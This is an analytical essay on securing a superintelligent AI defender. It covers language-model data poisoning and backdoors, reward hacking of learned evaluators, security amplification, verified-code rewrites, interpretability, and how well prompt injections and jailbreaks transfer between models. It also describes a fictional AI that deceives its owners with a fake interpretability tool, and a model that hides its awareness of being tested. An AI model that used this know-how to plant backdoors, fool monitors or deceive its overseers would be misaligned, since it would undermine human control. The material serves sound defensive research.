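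Researchers had often assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it saw the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

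A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model, even though the largest learned from over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1% of that data, the share in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, would have taken about 155,000 documents.

Thirteen billion weights is small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a more dangerous behaviour. They further trained a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In a separate test, with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.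 A defender could weaken backdoors this way, but it would have to keep poison out of the later data too. That would be hard for a defender that learns from a million hostile messages a day, because 250 poisoned ones would be a tiny fraction of what it reads.

A defender might test suspicious data by training a copy of its network on that data alone and checking whether the copy's behaviour changes. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that this test can fail. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples containing no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A copy trained on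 the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training was not the cause. When the researchers trained a copy for just as long on the poisoned lists alone, it produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, at most 4% of answers contained German.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple statistical model. In simplified form, let t be how strongly the network connects German with the task of continuing lists, and m how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so it requires only that

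t + m = 1

Training favours solutions that rely mostly on t. This has no visible effect on ordinary questions, because they don't ask for lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the name or any link to German, so they require t = 0. That leaves m = 1, and the network now connects German with the name.

The effect extends beyond hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner, all mislabelled as 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched digits with correct labels, the figure rose to 60.5%. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour in a language model. Mixing examples of an assistant cheating on its tasks with clean ones raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, and only under instructions like those in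 the poisoned examples.

The language models in these experiments had 4 to 8 billion weights, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. A defender's data might well meet that condition, since an attacker can copy the format of ordinary log entries or e-mails. The defender would therefore have to train the network on the full mixture and then test it for an unknown trigger.

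### A planner that exploits its own evaluator

A defender's networks can also mislead it when no enemy is involved. Suppose it wants a new arrangement of firewalls and access rights. A planner generates many candidates, a learned evaluator scores each for security, and the planner picks the highest-scoring one. If the evaluator wildly overrates one candidate in a million, a planner that considers 1,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding one that is overrated. A planner that considers ten million will almost certainly find several and pick one of them, because they will have the highest scores.

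Because this evaluator has errors, a longer search makes a bad choice more likely, whereas with a perfect evaluator it would give a better plan. A planner that follows the evaluator's gradient can find the errors much sooner, using the same calculation that an attacker uses to build adversarial examples.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers adversarial vulnerability a serious problem for training AI systems safely. Developers often train a main system using a second network that scores its behaviour. Training rewards the main system for any behaviour the scorer overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. Ordinary gradient training can find the scorer's errors even if the main system doesn't intend to exploit them.

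FAR.AI's researchers judge the risk to be high when the second network supplies the training signal, and lower when the main system only imitates examples or the second network only inspects the finished system. A defender could therefore keep one evaluator out of the search and use it once, on the final plan. But if the planner tries again after every rejection, the final check gradually becomes part of the search. Exact tests are safer where they exist, because no search can find an error in a correct test. For example, code can check whether a proposed network would let an outside machine connect to the backup server.

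### Dividing the input into small pieces

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method he called security amplification. It starts with a system that behaves well except on certain bad inputs and combines many copies of it into a larger system whose bad inputs are much harder to find. The main idea is that no copy sees the whole input.

A certain phrase in an e-mail might make a network fail. In Christiano's scheme, one copy of the network would process a single word and answer queries about it. Another would be told only that a sentence consists of certain numbered words, and would send queries about them as needed. A copy higher up might be told that the sender wants the reader to do A for reason B, where A and B are labels it can query. The system could then work out the sender's request without any copy reading the whole phrase.

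The argument that this makes attacks harder goes as follows:

1. Measure the complexity of a question by how many random attempts it would take to come up with it.
2. Suppose the simplest question that makes a copy fail is more complex than the smallest questions, which the system can't divide any further.
3. Suppose also that the system can divide every larger question into simpler ones.
4. The system can then keep dividing until every question is too simple to make a copy fail.
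5. Train a new network to imitate the whole group, build a larger group from copies of that network, and repeat. The simplest successful attack should become more complex each time.

Christiano started from human judgement. He thought it would be easy to test a careful person on about 100 million random questions, and he felt fairly safe assuming that none of them would be an attack, though he would not have assumed this for 10³⁰ questions.

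A defender could test a network on every possible input if those inputs were very small. A network that never receives more than 20 bits has only about a million possible inputs, so the defender can run it on all of them. But a network that combines two 20-bit answers has about a trillion, so testing every network this way would require very short answers at every level.

One objection is that dividing a task can destroy the information needed to do it. A good translator has to read the whole sentence, and a group whose members each see one word would do little better than a dictionary. Christiano accepted that his method would lose some abilities of this kind. The loss could be serious for a defender, because a program that reads private files and sends data to another computer may be spyware or a backup tool, and examining each part separately won't show which.

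Critics also argued that an attacker might control the whole group without making any single copy fail. Simple parts that pass messages to one another can often carry out any computation, so some inputs might make the group run a program of the attacker's choice. Return-oriented programming, an existing attack on ordinary software, similarly builds a hostile program out of pieces of legitimate code. Copies that see only part of the task are also less likely to notice such an attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also warns that one bad answer could "infect" the rest of the tree of questions.

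Taking a vote among copies of the defender helps when the copies fail at random, but ten identical copies that read the same misleading argument will probably all believe it. The group also has to judge at some point whether an argument as a whole is convincing, and Christiano was unsure how far it could divide that judgement.

He also stated a limit that matters more for an AI defender than for the people he started with. The method is meant to remove weaknesses that a network has copied from human judgement. It doesn't remove those that come from the training process, which would include ordinary adversarial examples. He later concluded that dividing tasks this way cannot work by itself. The defender would still need to make each network's input small enough to check every possible value, or prove that the network handles it correctly. It can do this for a field that identifies one of 4,096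 machines, but there is no known way to do it for the meaning of an e-mail.

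## Could a superintelligence replace its learned parts with verified code?

An AI defender could try to replace its neural networks with verified code instead of protecting them. It would work out what the networks have learned, write that knowledge as ordinary programs, and prove the programs correct. Researchers can already do this for very small networks with precisely defined tasks. Supporters expect a superintelligence to do it on a much larger scale, because it could put in far more skilled work than people can.

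### Two versions of the proposal

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written as a forecast, describes an AI that replaces many of its learned weights with code when it builds its successor. The AI, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed. In November 2027 it comes to understand its own network, a tangle of overlapping circuits produced by training. It then builds Agent-5, which is "somewhere between a neural net and a traditional computer program". The new code is readable, but very long and hard to follow.

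The scenario suggests four steps:

1. Run huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks and develop theories of how they work.
2. Use those theories to find understandable, more efficient programs for tasks such as recognising images, or predicting text as well as the early language model GPT-2.
3. Find out which techniques also work on larger networks, and improve them until they scale.
4. Use them to identify the important circuits in Agent-4.

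An AI might want to replace its learned parts with verified code even if it didn't care about security. Training improves a network through small changes, so the network can get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve. Networks also tend to learn many narrow rules of thumb where one general method would work better. For example, language models are much worse at arithmetic than calculators, and a designer who understood a model could build a calculator into it.

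Agent-5's code is readable, but nobody in the story proves it correct. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover methods, then deploying programs that come with machine-checkable proofs. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that networks have no special advantage once training is over. Training can follow a gradient, whereas a search through all possible Python programs cannot. But once a network has found a good method, ordinary software could run the same method, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance.

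Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the programs. An AI could write down what it knows, just as people can predict how a thrown ball will move and have also written down the laws of motion. Alternatively, a second AI with full access to the first one's weights could study them and write the program. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the first way may need an AI at least as capable as a person. That is a problem for anyone who wants guarantees before building such an AI, but a superintelligent defender would already have that ability.

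Tegmark (2025) conjectured in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be turned into code. Cats can't write programs and people can write down a modest part of what they know, so a superintelligence might be able to write down most of what it knows.

Two species are not much evidence for a trend. Even if the share of knowledge that a network can turn into code grows, the amount left over can grow too. Suppose one network has 100 units of knowledge and can turn 10% of it into code, which leaves 90 units. If its successor has 10,000 units and can turn 90% into code, 1,000 units are left. The defender would be no safer if hostile input could still reach those units.

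### Writing programs with proofs

In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested standard language models on 12,504 specifications in three programming languages. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (with a proof tool called Verus) and 27% in Lean. Dafny's automatic solver fills in many proof steps, while Lean leaves more of them to the model. On the easier task of proving that an existing program is correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

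The languages had different sets of problems, so those percentages are not directly comparable. *AlgoVeri*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, tests models on the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, with identical requirements. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, about half the 2025 figure, probably because the tasks are harder. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 40% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

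A superintelligence would probably excel at this work, because a proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check. A complete checker for the proof language MetaMath takes only 300 lines of Python. An AI can therefore try many ideas and know for certain when one has worked. It can also shorten the search by dividing a proof into parts. A proof with 40 steps and two options at each has about a trillion candidates, but splitting it into two halves of 20 steps leaves about two million. People needed enormous effort to write and verify seL4, the core of an operating system, and a superintelligence might do the same for all of a data centre's ordinary software.

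Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a proof of safety must exist for any safe system, because a computer has a finite number of states. This is true in principle, since one could prove that a property holds in every state by checking each in turn. But a computer with only a thousand bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, so the proof might be far too long for any machine to write.

All the vericoding tasks start with a finished specification. They measure how well an AI can prove what it is asked to prove, and give little indication of whether it could specify what makes an e-mail fraudulent.

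### Programs recovered from networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns small networks into Python programs without human help. They used 62 tasks that turn lists of whole numbers into a new list. Each network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that acts as its memory. For the task of adding two binary numbers, MIPS works like this:

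1. It searches for the smallest network that can learn the task without making any test errors.
2. It simplifies the weights and records the hidden state at each step. The 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, so the network is storing only two bits, which are the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry.
3. It makes a table that gives the next cluster for every combination of current cluster and input.
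4. It searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and writes this formula as a Python program.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, could not solve from the same kind of examples. Addition has an exact definition, so someone could prove that an extracted addition program is correct.

These networks had at most a few hundred thousand weights, and the researchers excluded every task that a network could not learn perfectly. A programmer could also have written code for the remaining tasks directly. MIPS shows that a network can contain a clean program that a machine can recover, but it does not show that networks trained on e-mails do.

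In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to replace only the attention heads in language models of up to about three billion weights. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine how much information each token takes from other tokens. The researchers recorded which tokens each head attended to in simple children's stories, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary, and asked it to write a Python program that would produce the same pattern. All 1,664 programs together cost about $150.

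The best program for each attention head overlapped with the head's real pattern by 69% on average in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B. When programs replaced the patterns of a quarter of the heads, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average.

Some of that success came from heads that do very little. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs, until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Many heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, so a very simple program can describe them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested, so they captured something useful. But the programs only determine where a head takes information from. The weights that determine what information it passes on were still there, along with the rest of the network.

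Neither project produced a readable program that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which *AI 2027* places in the second of its four steps.

### How well do people understand large models?

Recent results on individual neurons are more encouraging. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure.

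In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. These findings are encouraging for reading a network, but less so for replacing it piece by piece, because a fact usually has no single location.

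A description of most neurons is also far from a program with a proof. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a finding from the company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9%. A program based on the strongest 8% might therefore predict ordinary text nearly as well as the full model. But the loss is an average, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the weak activations add up to a large effect. The same problem weakened the proofs by Gross and colleagues, even for tiny transformers.

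An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead fish responding to pictures of people. A defender would have to test its explanation of a network against alternative explanations before relying on it, especially if it planned to delete the network.

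Some leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, which Lindsey attributes mainly to the needs of current safety work. For example, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people urgently need tools that detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity.

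*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model describes another's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the first and third models for accurate reconstruction. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. It can't supply a proof, though, because the model writing the descriptions is itself learned, and its training does not directly reward truthful descriptions.

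Nobody fully understands a large model yet, but that is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Human research teams are small and busy with urgent work, while Agent-4 in the scenario has hundreds of thousands of tireless researchers. *AI 2027* argues that abundant research labour would help interpretability more than most fields, because it depends more on thought than on computing power. If so, a superintelligence could plausibly understand its networks far better than anyone does now, though it would still need to turn that understanding into something safer than the networks.

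### An exact translation keeps every weakness

If the defender writes a program that gives the same output as its network on every input, every adversarial example that fools the network will also fool the program. In a sense, the network is already a program, because anyone could print its multiplications and additions as Python code with a trillion numbers in it. Translating the network into code makes the defender safer only if the new program behaves differently on the inputs that the network gets wrong, and someone has to know which inputs those are.

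Readable code can be easy to fool. The weighted sum with 10,000 inputs, for example, takes only one line of code, yet it is easy to fool. Hand-written spam filters had the same problem. If a rule blocks messages that contain "verify your password", a sender can write "confirm your passcode". The program may apply the rule without a bug, but because the rule is clear, an attacker can see exactly what to avoid.

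Rewriting a network as code works best when the network has learned an approximation of an exact rule. Two examples are the distance check that could replace the network for sorting points on two spheres and the binary addition program. A short program could also count the empty points next to a ring of stones in Go, which KataGo's network apparently fails to track. Determining whether the ring can still be saved is harder, because that depends on the moves that follow.

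The defender might do better to design new components than to translate old ones. It is easy to write a program that certainly stops, such as one that counts down from 100, but there is no general method for telling whether an arbitrary program will stop. Security engineers follow the same principle when they restrict how they build software from the start instead of trying to prove it safe later. A designer could likewise allow only components that come with a proof.

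Design choices affect how easy a network is to understand. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily understood neurons, and retrained it at the same size on the same data. Afterward, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Hayes and colleagues also mention modified transformers that can be converted into readable programs after training. These give precise results, but they have to follow a restricted design from the start, so the method doesn't help with existing networks.

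In this approach, the old network acts as an adviser. Tegmark compares it to a scientist who invents a new way to steer a rocket. People would ask the scientist for the method as code and verify the code, rather than put the scientist in the cockpit. The comparison works well for rockets because engineers can state where the rocket should go and how much fuel it may use.

### Knowledge that has no short program

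People recognise faces easily but can't write down how they do it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that learned systems for translation, image generation and conversation outperform anything people know how to program. A superintelligence might find programs that match these systems, or there might be no short ones. Recognising a lie, for example, depends on what the speaker knows and wants, and on how the world works. A program that did it well might need billions of separate facts.

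The length of the code alone wouldn't stop a superintelligence from verifying it, since a proof checker can work through billions of lines. The defender could keep the facts in a huge table and prove that a small program draws valid conclusions from them. But that proof would cover only the reasoning. If the table listed a supplier as always sending invoices on Fridays, and the supplier had since changed its habits, the program would reason correctly to a false conclusion. Most of the table would also be learned, partly from text that attackers could have written.

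Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a version of this that uses probabilities. Suppose a program starts by assuming that 1 e-mail in 100 is fraudulent, which is odds of 1 to 99. It multiplies the odds by 10 if the sender is new and by 5 if the message asks for money. An e-mail with both features has odds of 50 to 99, or a 34% chance of being fraudulent. A proof can confirm that the program always does this calculation correctly. But an attacker who writes from an established account avoids the first factor, and the estimate drops to 5%. The proof doesn't show that 10 and 5 were the right numbers, or that the program considers the right features.

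Some evidence suggests that making a detector readable currently makes it perform worse. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected individual neurons that seemed to respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the neurons, which had no labelled examples to learn from, and nobody tested either kind of detector as part of a proved system.

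These difficulties all arise in writing the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of it, with help from AI to make sure it leaves nothing out. But a specification is easy to get wrong even for simple programs. Stanford's *VeriBench launch* warns about AI-written proofs that look formal but miss the intended guarantee. An AI asked to verify an addition program might prove only that 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 5 = 8. A checker would accept both proofs even if the program were wrong for all other numbers.

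A specification for software in the physical world also includes assumptions about that world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a very general AI would stay close to its original goal. He notes that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This is a serious objection to a proof about everything an AI will ever do, but it matters less for a proof that one program checks passwords correctly, because that proof depends mainly on the processor working as documented.

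### The rewrite is planned by an unverified system

The defender would use its old networks to design their replacements. If an attacker has already hijacked or misled the old networks, those networks might put a weakness into the new code or write a specification that permits one.

Computer scientists have worried about a similar problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson described an attack on compilers, the programs that translate human-written source code into instructions for a processor. An attacker can hide a backdoor in, say, a login program as follows:

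1. Change the compiler's source code so that it adds the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile the compiler with itself and install the result.
4. Restore the original source code.

The login program now has a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code, and every later compiler passes it on.

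In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala proposes verified compilers as a small, safe model of an AI that improves itself. Suppose someone has proved that a compiler C is correct, which means that for every program P, the compiled version C(P) behaves exactly as P does. C's own source code is also a program, so if C compiles it, the new compiler behaves as that source code does and is therefore correct too. By induction, all later compilers are also correct. Each version may run faster than the last, but none can add a backdoor to a login program, because the compiled program would then not behave as its source code does.

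The CakeML compiler already compiles itself this way. The defender can check the result without trusting whoever wrote the code or the proof. A hijacked network could propose a malicious compiler, but it could not produce a valid proof that the compiler was correct.

The method works because a compiler has an obvious definition of correctness. If the defender wants a successor that judges e-mails better, there is no equivalent theorem to pass from one version to the next. It could still carry forward narrower guarantees, such as that no version may weaken the access controls.

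Chlipala also warns that a correct definition can leave too much freedom, because a program usually has many correct translations. Suppose a compiler serves many users, and it chooses between two correct translations of one user's program according to a secret in another user's. That choice leaks the secret, even though both translations are correct. He suggests that designers define a menu of complete behaviours, each of them safe, and let the system choose one, so that it can surprise them only once. A defender could apply this to its own rewrite, though it would first need a menu on which every option really was safe.

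*AI 2027* describes a rewrite that nobody can check. An AI called Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading networks, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 is deceiving its owners, but a defender with hijacked networks could deceive itself in much the same way. A small proof checker can catch false proofs, so it can catch a false report about what a network does only if the report comes with a theorem to check.

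### Which parts could become code first?

A partial rewrite avoids some of these difficulties because the defender can start with functions that have clear specifications. The table lists functions roughly from easiest to hardest to rewrite.

| Function | What a specification could require | What would probably stay learned |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing files and messages | Accept only inputs that follow the format, and never write outside the assigned memory | Almost nothing |
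| Access control | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | The decision about who should receive credentials |
| Running outside software | Each program uses only the files and addresses on its list | The decision about what belongs on the list |
| Planning | Every plan stays within stated limits | The choice between permitted plans |
| Detecting intruders | Report every known sign of attack | Recognising new kinds of attack |
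| Judging intent | Little beyond simple checks, such as a valid signature | Nearly everything |

Parsing is a good place to start, because the code that unpacks a file handles an attacker's data before any network does. Access control is also a strong candidate. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

The planner doesn't need to be verified. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an AI nobody understands could be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. To change the firewall, for example, the planner would have to prove that no outside machine could reach the backup server afterward, and a small verified program would check the proof before making the change. A hijacked planner would be limited to permitted plans, though it could still choose the worst of them.

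A similar rule could replace much of the work of a malware scanner. The defender could refuse to run any outside program without a proof that it reads only certain files and contacts only certain addresses. It would then not have to guess from the program's appearance whether it was dangerous. Spyware and a backup tool may do almost the same things, but the owner can specify the one address where backups should go, and there could be no valid proof that the spyware sends data only there. Very little existing software comes with such proofs, but a superintelligence could write many of them itself or rewrite the programs to make them easier to verify.

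This approach doesn't extend to messages from people. Tegmark's team is verifying the messaging app Signal, and a proof could guarantee that the app handles each message correctly, but not that the sender is telling the truth.

The defender could still change its procedures so that less depends on whether a message is true. For example, it could reset a password only for someone who holds a particular physical key. Verified code can enforce that rule however persuasive the person's story is. But an employee who really had lost the key would be locked out unless a person or a learned component could decide whether to believe them.

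## Could a rival exploit such a weakness in practice?

A weakness in a defender's neural network helps a rival only if the rival can find it, reach it with the right input, and gain something the defender can't take back. Suppose the defender in the data centre has been running for years and controls most of its region's computing power, and a newer AI run by someone else is trying to get in. The newer AI may be more capable, but the defender decides how many messages it reads from each sender and how much outsiders learn about its answers.

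### Finding an attack

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With full access, an attacker has the weights and can calculate gradients. With partial access, the attacker can send inputs and see the model's score for every possible output. With the least access, the attacker sees only the final text or label. The attack on KataGo used partial access. A stranger who writes to a careful defender might have even less, because the defender doesn't have to reply.

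The weights currently help an attacker less with language models than with image classifiers. Simple programs that follow gradients break most defended image classifiers far more effectively than a person could. Nasr and colleagues found such programs slow and unreliable on text. One standard method queries the model about 256,000 times to produce a phrase of 20 tokens, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. A superintelligent attacker might make much better use of the weights.

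The attacker needs many attempts, and the defender would probably notice thousands of strange messages. The attacker is safer practising on a different model and sending the defender only the finished attack.

### Attacks prepared on another model

An attack transfers if it also works on a model that the attacker did not develop it against. The program trained to beat KataGo transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues report that, without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. (*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives an earlier figure of around 3% for both.) The program chose its moves by predicting KataGo's, so its predictions were often wrong against other opponents. Even at 3.5%, it would need only about 29 games, on average, to win once.

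The team's Go expert, who understood the trick, did much better, adapting it to Leela Zero after only a few games of trial and error and then winning often. The low figures therefore measure how well one fixed program coped with an unfamiliar opponent, and a rival that could adapt would do better.

Transfer between language models is often much stronger, but it depends on which model the attack first worked on. After the public contest described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful prompt injections on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Injections that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5.

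*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found that the injections that beat the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that beat the weaker ones. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested text hidden in research papers to make AI reviewers score the papers higher. Text prepared on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's scores by an average of 2.72 points, while text prepared on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15.

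Attacks prepared on weaker models sometimes work on stronger ones. *JailBound* (2026) prepared jailbreaks on an open model with 14 billion weights, and about a fifth of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the method that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43% of the time.

| Prepared on | Used against | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Leela Zero | 6.1% of games |
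| KataGo | ELF OpenGo | 3.5% of games |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Each other model in the contest | 44% to 81% |
| Qwen3 VL | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Other models browsing the web | 82.5% on average |
| Open model with 14 billion weights | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (jailbreaks) | 20.8% |

The rows come from different tests, and the contest's participants could use what they learned from one model against another, which may make transfer look stronger than it is. Still, a newcomer's chances depend on whether it is more robust than the defender. If the defender is the most robust AI in existence, its rivals can practise only on less robust models, and most of the attacks they find will fail against it. If the newcomer is more robust, it can practise on copies of itself, and the attacks it finds will probably work on the older defender. An entrenched AI that stopped improving would gradually lose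 the protection of being the most robust.

All these language models also learned from similar text in similar ways. A superintelligence that had redesigned itself might have little in common with any model a rival could obtain.

### Secret weights and limited queries

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, because such secrets tend to leak. By that standard, a defender shouldn't depend on hiding its weights, although hiding them prevents some attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared jailbreaks written as text with jailbreaks made of numbers that researchers insert directly into a model's internal calculation. Text jailbreaks are known to transfer between models, but the numerical ones almost never transferred, even between models whose internal lists of numbers had the same length. So hiding a model's weights makes it hard to prepare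 attacks that depend on their fine detail, but not attacks that depend on what a sentence means.

The defender can also make its weights hard to steal. If they fill a terabyte, an intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in a little over two hours. If verified code limits all outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying them takes about 93 days, which leaves plenty of time to discover the theft. Protecting the weights is harder for a defender that runs copies of itself in many places, because a rival that captures a single machine may get the weights from it.

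Query limits work best against an attacker who has no good substitute model to practise on. In the contest, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success, which would take more than six months at a limit of one message a day. But an attacker with several different injections that each have a 44% chance of transferring would probably need only two or three messages. If the attempts were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 6%.

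### Several models that must agree

The defender could require several different networks to approve a program before running it. If each one wrongly approves 1% of hostile programs, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one hostile program in a million gets past three of them. But attacks that fool one network often transfer to others, so the mistakes are related and more hostile programs would get through.

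In the contest, attacks beat Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, and 44% to 81% of a sample of those attacks also beat another model, depending on the model. Requiring a second model to agree would therefore lower the rate to roughly 0.2% to 0.4%. If the second model instead failed on 5% of attacks, independently of Opus 4.5, the rate would be 0.025%. The group is only somewhat more robust than its strongest member, as one would expect if most attacks that beat the strongest model also beat the rest.

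Researchers have tried to train networks to make different mistakes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reported that its training method greatly reduced the transfer of attacks between image classifiers in a group. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated this defence and twelve others, nearly all of which their designers had already tested against adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had earlier broken several combinations of weak defences, including a group of detectors, using only small changes to the image.

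Requiring the networks to agree also makes some attacks easier. A rival has to fool every network to get a hostile program approved, but only one to get a harmless program rejected. An attacker who wants to stop the defender from installing an urgent update would prefer that more networks had to agree.

### Randomness

A defender could randomly change its networks or inputs so that an attacker never knows exactly what to target. In 2024, a defence for image classifiers, "ensemble everything everywhere", combined noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of a network. It appeared to classify 62% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced this to 11% with standard adaptive methods.

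The randomness had mostly hidden the gradient. A single noisy calculation gives a misleading slope for each pixel, so a simple attack fails. An attacker can recover a useful slope by averaging many such calculations. Sometimes averaging is unnecessary. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a defence that chose at random among several networks. An ordinary attack found images that fooled all of them because they shared the same architecture.

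Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its proof holds even against an attacker who knows all about the noise, though only for small changes to an input.

Choosing a network at random can still make an attack less reliable. If the defender has ten networks and picks one at random for each message, an attack that fools only one of them works a tenth of the time. A rival with one attempt will probably fail, but a rival that can send ten such messages has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

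### A brief error and a lasting loss of control

Whether one successful attack is enough depends on what the defender can undo. It could keep an approved copy of its weights in read-only memory and have verified code restore them every hour. An intruder who altered the running network would then lose control within the hour, unless they could also change the stored copy or the code that restores it. But the restored weights would have the same weakness, so the defender has to block the attack or retrain before the rival repeats it. Retraining made KataGo harder to attack again, but the defender would have to watch for poisoned examples in the training data.

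To do any of this, the defender has to notice that something went wrong. Attackers in the contest struggled to hide what they had done when they faced the best models. When an injection made the model take the harmful action, Opus 4.5's final reply revealed the attack in roughly three-quarters of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in about half. The remaining cases would show up only in a record of the model's actions. The defender could have separate code keep this record, then compare it with the model's report.

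Some losses are permanent even if the defender discovers them within a second. It can't take back a secret once an outsider has read it, or repair a machine that it has physically destroyed. A rival with one reliable attack would aim to cause a loss of this kind, for example by stealing the keys that authorise changes to the defender. The defender's owner can therefore gain a great deal by slowing down actions that could cause permanent losses, or by requiring a proof or a person's approval for them, even if the network stays easy to fool.

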